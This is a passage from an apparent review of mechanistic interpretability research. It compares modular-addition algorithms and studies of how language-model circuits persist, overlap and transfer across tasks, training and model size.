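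Rotation is the Clock algorithm that GPT-J may also use for ordinary addition. Zhong and colleagues found that networks very similar to those of Nanda and colleagues often use a different one, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them:

midpoint = ½ (cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb).

At frequency k = 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 4.5 sevenths of a turn, as does the midpoint of 6 and 3, which also add up to 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at one seventh of a turn. All pairs that add up to 2 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. The rest of the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

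Unlike the Clock algorithm, this method produces a weaker signal for some pairs of inputs than for others. The distance of the midpoint from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3. At this frequency, the signal is therefore much weaker for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4, although the answer is the same. With a modulus of 12, the numbers 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so the network has to use other frequencies. In the Clock algorithm, the score depends only on a + b − c, so the difference between the inputs has no effect. Marr expected different algorithms for the same function to differ in this way when pushed to their limits.

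Which algorithm a network learns depends on fairly minor choices in its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of their networks and the strength of attention, and found that the networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. The Pizza algorithm uses averaging, which suits a network whose attention gives every position equal weight. The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, and Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to attention. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some contained both algorithms. These networks do not share a circuit or, at this level of detail, an algorithm.

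### Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm

Networks might still share a more abstract algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) made an early proposal of this kind, generalising rotation to a larger family of tasks that includes combining two reorderings of a list. It proposed that networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later trained networks on the reordering task under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, so proposals about a shared algorithm can be wrong.

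*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes a new proposal based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 10 belongs to both cosets.

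A prime modulus such as 7 can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle at a given frequency. In the table of scores for 5 + 4, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at the first frequency, 2, 5 and 6 at the second, and 0, 2 and 4 at the third. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all narrow down the answer this way, and they call the shared procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

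They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times as large needs only eight. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three kinds of network. In networks with one to four layers, they also replaced the neurons' activity with fitted sine waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent under a wide range of training settings.

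McCracken and colleagues' procedure is a coarse description of how the network works, at Marr's algorithmic level. It specifies a representation (waves at a few frequencies) and a way of using it (collecting evidence from each frequency), which excludes other ways of adding, such as counting up or looking up a memorised sum. In an appendix, they place the procedure at Marr's computational level. But they also compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with a queue or a linked list, and that comparison is closer to Marr's usage.

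However, it leaves out how the network gets from a and b to information about their sum, the step where Clock and Pizza differ. Replacing rotation with averaging changes the network's behaviour because it weakens the signal for some pairs of inputs, whereas replacing a queue with a linked list does not change the order in which breadth-first search visits rooms. Predicting which sums would be hard for a network therefore requires knowing whether it uses rotation or averaging.

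The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron whose activity follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem, so most of the empirical content is the finding that neurons do follow sine waves and that a few frequencies suffice. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 are better evidence for the link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because they preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. But the number of frequencies isn't universal. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs use about n/2 frequencies instead of a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other tasks of this family, including the reordering task.

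### Circuits across training and model size

Language models are a harder test, because nobody can list all the reasonable ways to complete a sentence. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in the Pythia models on four simple tasks, including the indirect object task. The models they studied had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the developers had saved 154 versions of each during training on 300 billion tokens.

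The heads in a circuit could change while the model's performance stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head lost that role just as a head in another layer took it on.

To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps of the indirect object circuit at the end of training and checked whether the same steps mattered at earlier stages. For each step they computed

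score = effect of ablating the proposed heads ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could affect the next step.

If ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.2 through the name movers, and ablating all the earlier heads lowered it by 2 through the same route, the score would be 60 per cent. The actual scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that directly affect the answer. They stayed fairly stable as individual heads changed roles, and were also high in the larger models.

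This is good evidence that the described steps persist, although the method was better suited to confirming them than to finding new ones. At each stage, Tigges and colleagues selected heads that passed tests for the relevant functions, then measured how much those heads mattered. With a score of 50 per cent, another mechanism could account for the other half of the effect. Still, the method could have shown that a step had not persisted. If the name movers had begun to get their information from somewhere other than the S-inhibition heads, the score for that step would have fallen.

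The algorithm differed somewhat between models. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads, unlike the larger ones. All the Pythia circuits included copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names that appeared earlier. These heads lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 small but help the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score. As with modular addition, the models are alike under a coarse description ("detect the repeated name, avoid it, and copy the other") and differ under a finer one. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that all their models share an architecture and a training setup.

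Trott compared versions of Pythia that differed only in their random starting weights, with nine versions at each of four sizes. The experiment measured how much each head attended to the immediately preceding token, as the early head in the induction circuit must. Strong attention of this kind appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at all sizes, though slightly earlier in larger models. Its location varied much more than its timing. In the smallest model, it developed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output, so the experiment does not establish that the models matched in function.

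### Many circuits from one model

Before concluding that two models have different circuits, researchers need to know how much the circuits they find in a single model can differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) measured this with a copying task, a form of induction with a longer pattern to match. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target.

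The researchers varied only how common the prompts' words were in Pythia's training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them, with three sets of prompts for each condition. Across five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits. To find each circuit, a search algorithm called ACDC started with every connection between components. It replaced what each connection carried with activity from a prompt that lacked the repetition, and removed the connection if the output barely changed.

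Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. In the smallest model, the overlap was 0.76 between bands and 0.80 within them.

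The circuits performed much more alike than they looked. In the largest model, they had an average accuracy of 88 per cent on the band they came from and 86 per cent on the others, and the difference was no greater than about 3 percentage points in any model. However, the circuits were not equally good substitutes in both directions. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues plausibly attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

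### The shared core

Makou and colleagues found that the connections shared by the circuits in all five conditions, the strict core, retained 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Keeping connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap to the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. This may be because a model can send the same information by several routes, so that each circuit needs only one of them and different circuits can use different ones. Heads that attend to the previous token were especially common in the strict core, as were induction heads in the larger models, which fits the standard account of induction.

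Makou and colleagues also report that connections specific to one band help on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In the largest model, for instance, adding such connections to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. But in all five models, the increase on a circuit's own band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the researchers added everything in the circuit outside the core, including connections found in several bands. If so, the result repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer well and provides little evidence about the connections unique to one band.

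A further experiment swapped activity at the last token between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the prompt that the activity came from at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the bands matched. However, the best results came from late layers, in some models the last or second to last, where the model may already have found the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words, but is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer the same way.

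### Testing components or connections

How faithful a circuit appears depends on what the researcher keeps intact. Suppose a head sends information to ten later components, and the search selects only one of these connections. In an edge-level evaluation, the researcher keeps that connection and corrupts the other nine, while in a source-level evaluation, the researcher keeps all ten because the head belongs to the circuit. According to Makou and colleagues, most research on circuits uses source-level evaluation or something close to it.

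When they evaluated the strict core both ways, source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. They call this inflation, which is fair if the claim is about particular connections. But a researcher who claims only that certain heads are sufficient for a task can reasonably keep everything those heads send. Merullo and colleagues compared heads in this sense when they found that two tasks shared 78 per cent of their most important heads, so their result does not show whether the heads used the same connections.

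### Whether the test could have found a difference

A method that never detects different mechanisms would also have produced these results, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks had the opposite effect, so the two rules depended on different components.

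The researchers applied their method to the six networks. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, at least in small networks designed to have one. It is less certain that it would detect two competing mechanisms that arose naturally in a language model.

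In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, Makou and colleagues again found circuits that differed in structure but worked almost equally well on every band. The asymmetry between rare and common words did not recur. The rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the asymmetry in the copying task.

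Makou and colleagues note that they studied one model family and varied only word frequency. They also note that their circuits do not distinguish between positions in the prompt or between features within a component, so the model might process rare words differently at either of these finer levels. They did find one effect of frequency, which is that the model reaches its answer in later layers when the words are rare.

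All the circuits found in a given model describe the same weights, so differences between them need not reflect differences in how the model works. Makou and colleagues suggest three sources for these differences: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs can each do the task, or the model itself contains independent routes to the answer. Their evidence supports the first two directly and is consistent with the third. Unstable searches also affect comparisons between models. If two searches of the same model can overlap by only 0.39, a similar overlap between two stages of training would not show that the model had changed. Some of the changes in circuit membership that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore have come from their search method. Their finding that one name mover head stopped moving names is stronger evidence of a real change, because they tested that head's behaviour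 directly.

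## Whether a circuit belongs to its task

If a circuit explains how a model performs a task, most of its parts should appear on any of the task's inputs, and unrelated tasks should have different circuits. Researchers who study one circuit at a time often test neither expectation. They check that the circuit works on its own and that the model fails without it, but removing a part that every task needs would make the model fail on all of them.

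### Six tasks in five models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and easy and hard science exam questions from the ARC benchmark.

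Patching every component separately on thousands of prompts would be slow, so they estimated the effects. They paired each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. For each component, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two versions by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in that activity. Of the two methods they used, EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP changes how the gradient is calculated to predict the effects of patching more accurately.

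For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores formed that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these. Li and Subramani then calculated three quantities:

- Reuse: the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over the examples.
- Necessity: how much more accuracy the model loses without the task's circuit than without an equally large random set of other components, as a fraction of its normal accuracy.
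- Specificity gap: the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other five tasks' circuits.

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy at addition by 60 points, and removing the circuits for other tasks lowers it by an average of 59 points. The gap is only 1 point, so the circuit is barely specific to addition. Li and Subramani repeated the full analysis with single MLP neurons as the circuit components.

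| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits recur across examples, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron-level circuits are much more task-specific, but few of the neurons that matter on one example matter on most of the others. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activity with its average instead of zero.

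Much of the component-level result comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. On addition, EAP-IG selected 24 components per example, and on average 23.7 of them were MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block from a model will damage almost any task, so the tiny gap on addition is little evidence about circuits like the one Wang and colleagues described, which consisted of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The high share of MLP blocks also undermines the measure of necessity, because the random set was supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, and too few remain in the rest of the model.

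RelP selected more attention heads. Its gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. But ablating its circuits did only slightly more harm than ablating random components, so it could hardly have done much more harm than ablating other tasks' circuits.

The choice of method also affected a circuit's components more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

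### Why neurons rarely recur

A model can handle different examples in similar ways even when their circuits share few neurons. Li and Subramani studied features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. On the indirect object task, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each example's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

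A model that represents "Mary" and "Susan" with different features would produce this result even if it followed the same steps for both. A list of its features would vary with the names, but "copy the name that is not repeated" would describe every case. The measure of reuse counts parts, so it does not distinguish a change in content from a change in procedure.

Features were about as specific as neurons but were reused far less than components. Their mean reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model and over 90 per cent for components. Most of the gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons.

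The neuron-level circuits also leave out attention heads, since only MLP blocks contain these neurons. That probably explains why ablating the neuron-level circuit for the indirect object task did not reduce accuracy. The other tasks might have more consistent circuits at a fine scale if the search could include parts of attention heads.

### An old circuit on new sentences

A task can also take several forms, and a circuit that recurs across sentences with one template may not work on sentences with another. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat both names. One version inserts "Mary was happy" into the usual example, between the trip to the store and the gift, and a longer version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench". Wang and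 colleagues had tried similar sentences only on the full model. The procedure Wang and colleagues described discards every repeated name, so it has no name left to output in either version.

The table gives the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names.

| Appearances of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
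| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, which is to mean-ablate every connection outside it. In the original sentences, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". When the circuit runs alone on the new sentences, those heads therefore receive information only about the repetition of "John", the name the model should suppress. In the full model, several of the heads attended about equally to both repetitions.

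Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that would match the model on the new sentences. These circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. The second "Mary" required 10 connections beyond the original 110, and the third required another 10. The revised circuits reproduced just under 80 per cent of the model's gap. Their connections overlap heavily with the original's, by 92 and 85 per cent, partly because the researchers built them by adding to the original circuit. The evidence about heads is stronger, because path patching across the whole model again found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads.

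GPT-2 small thus reused the same parts on sentences for which the published algorithm gives no answer. How it chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. One of the previous token heads attends mostly to the name that comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". An account of the circuit covering both kinds of sentence would have to include this preference for the first name, which nobody could have noticed in sentences that repeat only one name.

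### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer between variants on a larger scale. Besides the indirect object task and addition, they used sequence completion (the copying pattern of induction) and entity binding. In entity binding, for example, the model has to predict what box D contains, given that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C. The variants changed a task's complexity (three people instead of two), its syntax (passive instead of active) or its subject matter (single letters instead of names).

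They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. Each circuit kept 5 per cent of the model's connections. They measured faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit's gap − baseline gap) ÷ (model's gap − baseline gap),

where each gap is the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, and the baseline is the gap that remains after ablating everything. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. Transfer failed if a circuit from one variant scored lower on another than that variant's own circuit did, by more than chance variation among the test prompts could explain.

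| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Some of the failures on that task were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits also overlapped less when their positions in the list were further apart.

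Across all the tasks, however, overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that did not transfer at all.

Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer occurs when one mechanism includes the other, or when the two partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work for sums of three. This could happen even if the model followed the same procedure for both, since a circuit found on two numbers need not include the connections that carry a third. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

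### Letting the data define the groups

An ordinary search averages connection scores over all the examples, so it returns one circuit however many mechanisms the model uses. Rai and colleagues showed the problem by mixing two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, as high as addition's own circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for entity binding's own circuit.

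The mixed circuit shared 28 per cent of its connections with both tasks' circuits, 15 per cent with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent with neither. The search had mostly combined two circuits. A researcher who knew only the high faithfulness scores could have mistaken the result for one mechanism that served both tasks.

To address this, they sort the examples before searching. For each example, they record which connections account for 99 per cent of the total score. They compress each record to 20 numbers and group similar ones with k-means, the algorithm that Lippl and colleagues used to find clusters of reasoning steps. They then run the usual search separately on each group, so they no longer have to assume that everything they call "addition" uses the same mechanism.

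In GPT-2 small, the sorting divided a mix of indirect object and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Each group's circuit was faithful mainly on prompts from its own task. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, every circuit covered both tasks.

Within a task, the results were less convincing. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the sorting put nearly all the indirect object prompts and most of the entity binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant. But the variants differ in wording or position, and the scores might reflect only those differences rather than a difference in mechanism. Faithfulness, which is a better test, gave a clear division in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, compared with two for random groups. For pairs that had transferred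 in at least one direction, sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones.

In the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues specified the number of groups themselves, because the automatic choice produced too many. Someone also has to work out what the examples in a group have in common, and Rai and colleagues do not yet have a way to assign new examples to groups. The method is best at suggesting where a mechanism might change, which researchers can then test.

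### What each study changed and measured

These results seem to conflict with those of Makou and colleagues, whose circuits for a copying task overlapped little but worked almost interchangeably. They also seem to conflict with each other, since Li and Subramani could hardly tell the circuits of different tasks apart by ablating them, whereas the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for one task failed on another. But the studies changed different things and scored the results differently.

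| Study | What changed | Parts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | How common the words are | Connections | Run the circuit alone and count right answers |
| Nainani and colleagues | How often a name appears | Heads and connections | Run the circuit alone and compare it with the model |
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, complexity or subject matter | Connections | Run the circuit alone and look for a shortfall |
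| Li and Subramani | The whole task | Components or neurons | Ablate the circuit and count lost answers |

Ablating a circuit and running it alone can give opposite answers about whether it is specific to its task, even in the same model. Suppose addition needs parts P and Q, and entity binding needs parts P and R. Ablating the entity-binding circuit removes P, so addition fails, and the circuit seems as important to addition as the addition circuit. Running the entity-binding circuit alone leaves out Q, so the model cannot add, and the circuit seems specific to entity binding.

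Whether two tasks appear to share a circuit also depends on whether the circuit is defined by its components or by the connections between them. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but receive its information through different connections. For the sentences with repeated names, Nainani and colleagues found that the new circuits had the same heads as the old one and differed only in their added connections, so a comparison of heads would have missed the difference.

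Their original circuit would also pass the transfer tests in the other two studies that ran circuits alone. It usually gave the right name, so it would do well on accuracy. Rai and colleagues counted only shortfalls, so a circuit that scored too high would count as a success. A circuit can therefore transfer by these standards while misrepresenting how the model behaves on the new prompts. Comparing the circuit's score with the model's, and counting differences in either direction, would catch this.

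Conversely, some of the failures that Rai and colleagues counted may be compatible with a shared mechanism. A test for shortfalls could also have found one-way transfer between Makou and colleagues' rare-word and common-word circuits, which was probably caused by a difference in size. Size cannot explain Rai and colleagues' results, because they gave all their circuits the same number of connections. But the search for a harder variant's circuit may still select connections that an easier variant never needs.

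Whether a circuit still works on new prompts probably depends most on what changed in them. Replacing common words with rare ones changes neither the copying task nor the positions of the relevant words. Makou and colleagues also removed the ten unrelated words from the middle of each prompt. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the circuits for long and short prompts overlapped by only 0.54, but each lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy on the other's prompts. Adding a third number to a sum or a second repeated name to a sentence gives the model more information to use, and a circuit may lack the connections that carry it. In entity binding, the mechanism itself may change. Rai and colleagues cite work that found three interacting mechanisms where earlier research had described one circuit.

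The search method also affects how much accuracy a circuit retains. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits as small as those from ACDC retained only 2 to 15 per cent of accuracy in all but the smallest model, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC. They suggest that ranking connections one by one, as EAP-IG does, can leave gaps between the selected parts. The circuits in the other two 2026 studies came wholly or partly from EAP-IG. Many of those that Rai and colleagues tested were faithful on their own variants, so the problem does not invalidate their results, but the 136 comparisons would be worth repeating with another method.

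### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani found that 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Of the three attention heads, one put 7.9 times as much attention on the marker at the start of the text as on the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to the words relevant to each task. The MLP blocks might store knowledge or put tokens into a form that later layers can use, but Li and Subramani did not test what the blocks do.

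They also divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components specific to one task, this time keeping only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Ablating the task-specific components mostly harmed other tasks as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating them removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

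Li and Subramani suggest that this reuse of parts across tasks could be a strength. A model whose operations serve many purposes may handle new tasks by combining them. Circuit researchers have hoped to find such general parts since the early work on induction heads. But identifying a part that helps with addition, logic and science questions cannot explain what the model does differently when it adds. Explaining that would require describing what the part computes on each task and how other parts use the result.

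Overlap between circuits is, alone, weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani make this point about the 78 per cent of heads that Merullo and colleagues found in common between two tasks. Merullo and colleagues did have a useful comparison, because the indirect object circuit shared far fewer components with the circuits for two less similar tasks. Supporting a claim of shared algorithms requires that kind of comparison, and ideally an intervention that changes the model's behaviour on both tasks in the way the algorithm predicts.

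General-purpose components also make it harder to change one ability without affecting others. Editing an MLP block to correct a fact, or ablating a circuit to remove a dangerous skill, could damage every task that uses the same components. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less directly to methods that change a particular direction in a model's activations, since two tasks can use different directions within the same block. Their experiments did not cover larger models or multi-step tasks, where components might be more specialised or more widely shared.

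## Which level best predicts behaviour on new tasks

No published study appears to have compared the levels on the same models and the same new tasks, so the evidence comes from separate experiments. Most test the easiest case, a familiar task with new inputs. The best predictions so far have come from knowing a model's algorithm and where in the network to find its variables. Predictions from the training objective are less precise but don't require looking inside the network. Researchers know much less about predicting how a model will do on a different task or after further training.

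### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict language models' mistakes from their training objective, much as biologists expect birds that hide seeds for months to have a good memory for places. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models do better when the right answer is common text, which is also the prediction behind Ku and colleagues' letter-counting example. One test was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was improbable. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

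Bayes' rule suggests why this might happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer).

For a program that implements the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor has no effect. Suppose instead that a model implements the cipher imperfectly, and its first factor is 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for a similar wrong one. If the wrong answer is 20 times as common in English, it scores higher, by 2 to 0.9. GPT-4 made at least one mistake of this kind, giving "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

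The effect still appeared in a preview version of o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that its accuracy on the cipher was 47 per cent for the least probable answers and 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. They suggest that the model may favour probable text as it writes, or may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

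The second explanation fits what *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports about DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model. R1 decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning text repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because it "does not make sense in English". When R1 had to encode a message, so that the right answer was gibberish, it failed all five times, though its intermediate steps were correct. These are only a few attempts at single prompts, and both models are now old. The full cipher test would be easy to repeat on current reasoning models, but it would need messages hard enough for them to make mistakes.

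The o1 result supports the theory less strongly than the GPT-4 results do, because McCoy and colleagues could have explained either outcome. They had argued that training in reasoning might make o1 less sensitive to probability, but also that its training in next-word prediction might preserve the effect. A forecast based on the training objective also gives only the direction of an effect, not its size.

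### Whether the same connections stay important

If a model uses one circuit throughout a task, it may be more likely to cope with new cases than a model that switches between circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measurement. The first step is to divide a task into subtasks, such as sums with different numbers of digits. For each subtask, every connection e in the network gets a score,

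c(e) = average of (L with e ablated − L for the full model),

where L measures the model's performance. Sun then ranks the connections by their scores and calculates the correlation between the rankings for two subtasks. Suppose three connections rank 1, 2, 3 on short sums and 1, 3, 2 on long ones. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation between randomly chosen pairs of subtasks.

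Sun first studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, using 64 subtasks in which each number had between one and eight digits. When Sun used a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for treating two circuits as equivalent, the subtasks fell into roughly five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers does not affect the answer. Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that addition is commutative.

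This match is interesting, but Sun did not use it to forecast accuracy. The method needs prompts and correct answers from every subtask, including those with the longest numbers, so anyone who can apply it can already measure accuracy directly. A forecast would use the circuits for numbers of up to four digits to predict accuracy on longer ones. Sun also reports no overall figure for how well differences between circuits predict differences in accuracy.

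The second case was Boolean expressions in the language model phi-1.5. Parentheses don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, so Sun expected a competent model to use the same circuit with and without them. The circuits differed significantly, and adding parentheses lowered performance by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation. For example, "not False and False" is false, whereas "not (False and False)" is true. Sun therefore expected different circuits for these expressions. The circuits did differ, and accuracy was stable.

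The same measurement is therefore a bad sign in one case and a good sign in the other, depending on whether the researcher thinks the two subtasks need different circuits. Researchers can disagree about this. A calculator can use one procedure for both 2 + 3 × 4 and (2 + 3) × 4, because the procedure includes working out the order of operations. A model with a general method for Boolean expressions might likewise use one circuit for all of them, and by Sun's reasoning the circuit's stability would look like a fault.

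In the third case, Sun asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements about sport were plausible, such as one in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy and circuit stability. However, the subtasks were random fifths of the same dataset, so the measurement shows how much the circuit varies from sample to sample. Step-by-step prompts also differ from ordinary ones in many ways, any of which might make the circuits more alike without improving the answers.

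### Testing for an algorithm's variables

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made much more specific predictions. They wanted to estimate whether Llama 3 8B's answer to a particular prompt was right, using algorithms that earlier studies had found. They used five tasks:

- the indirect object task
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two others
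- RAVEL, which tests the recall of facts
- MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions
- UnlearnHP, a test of following instructions

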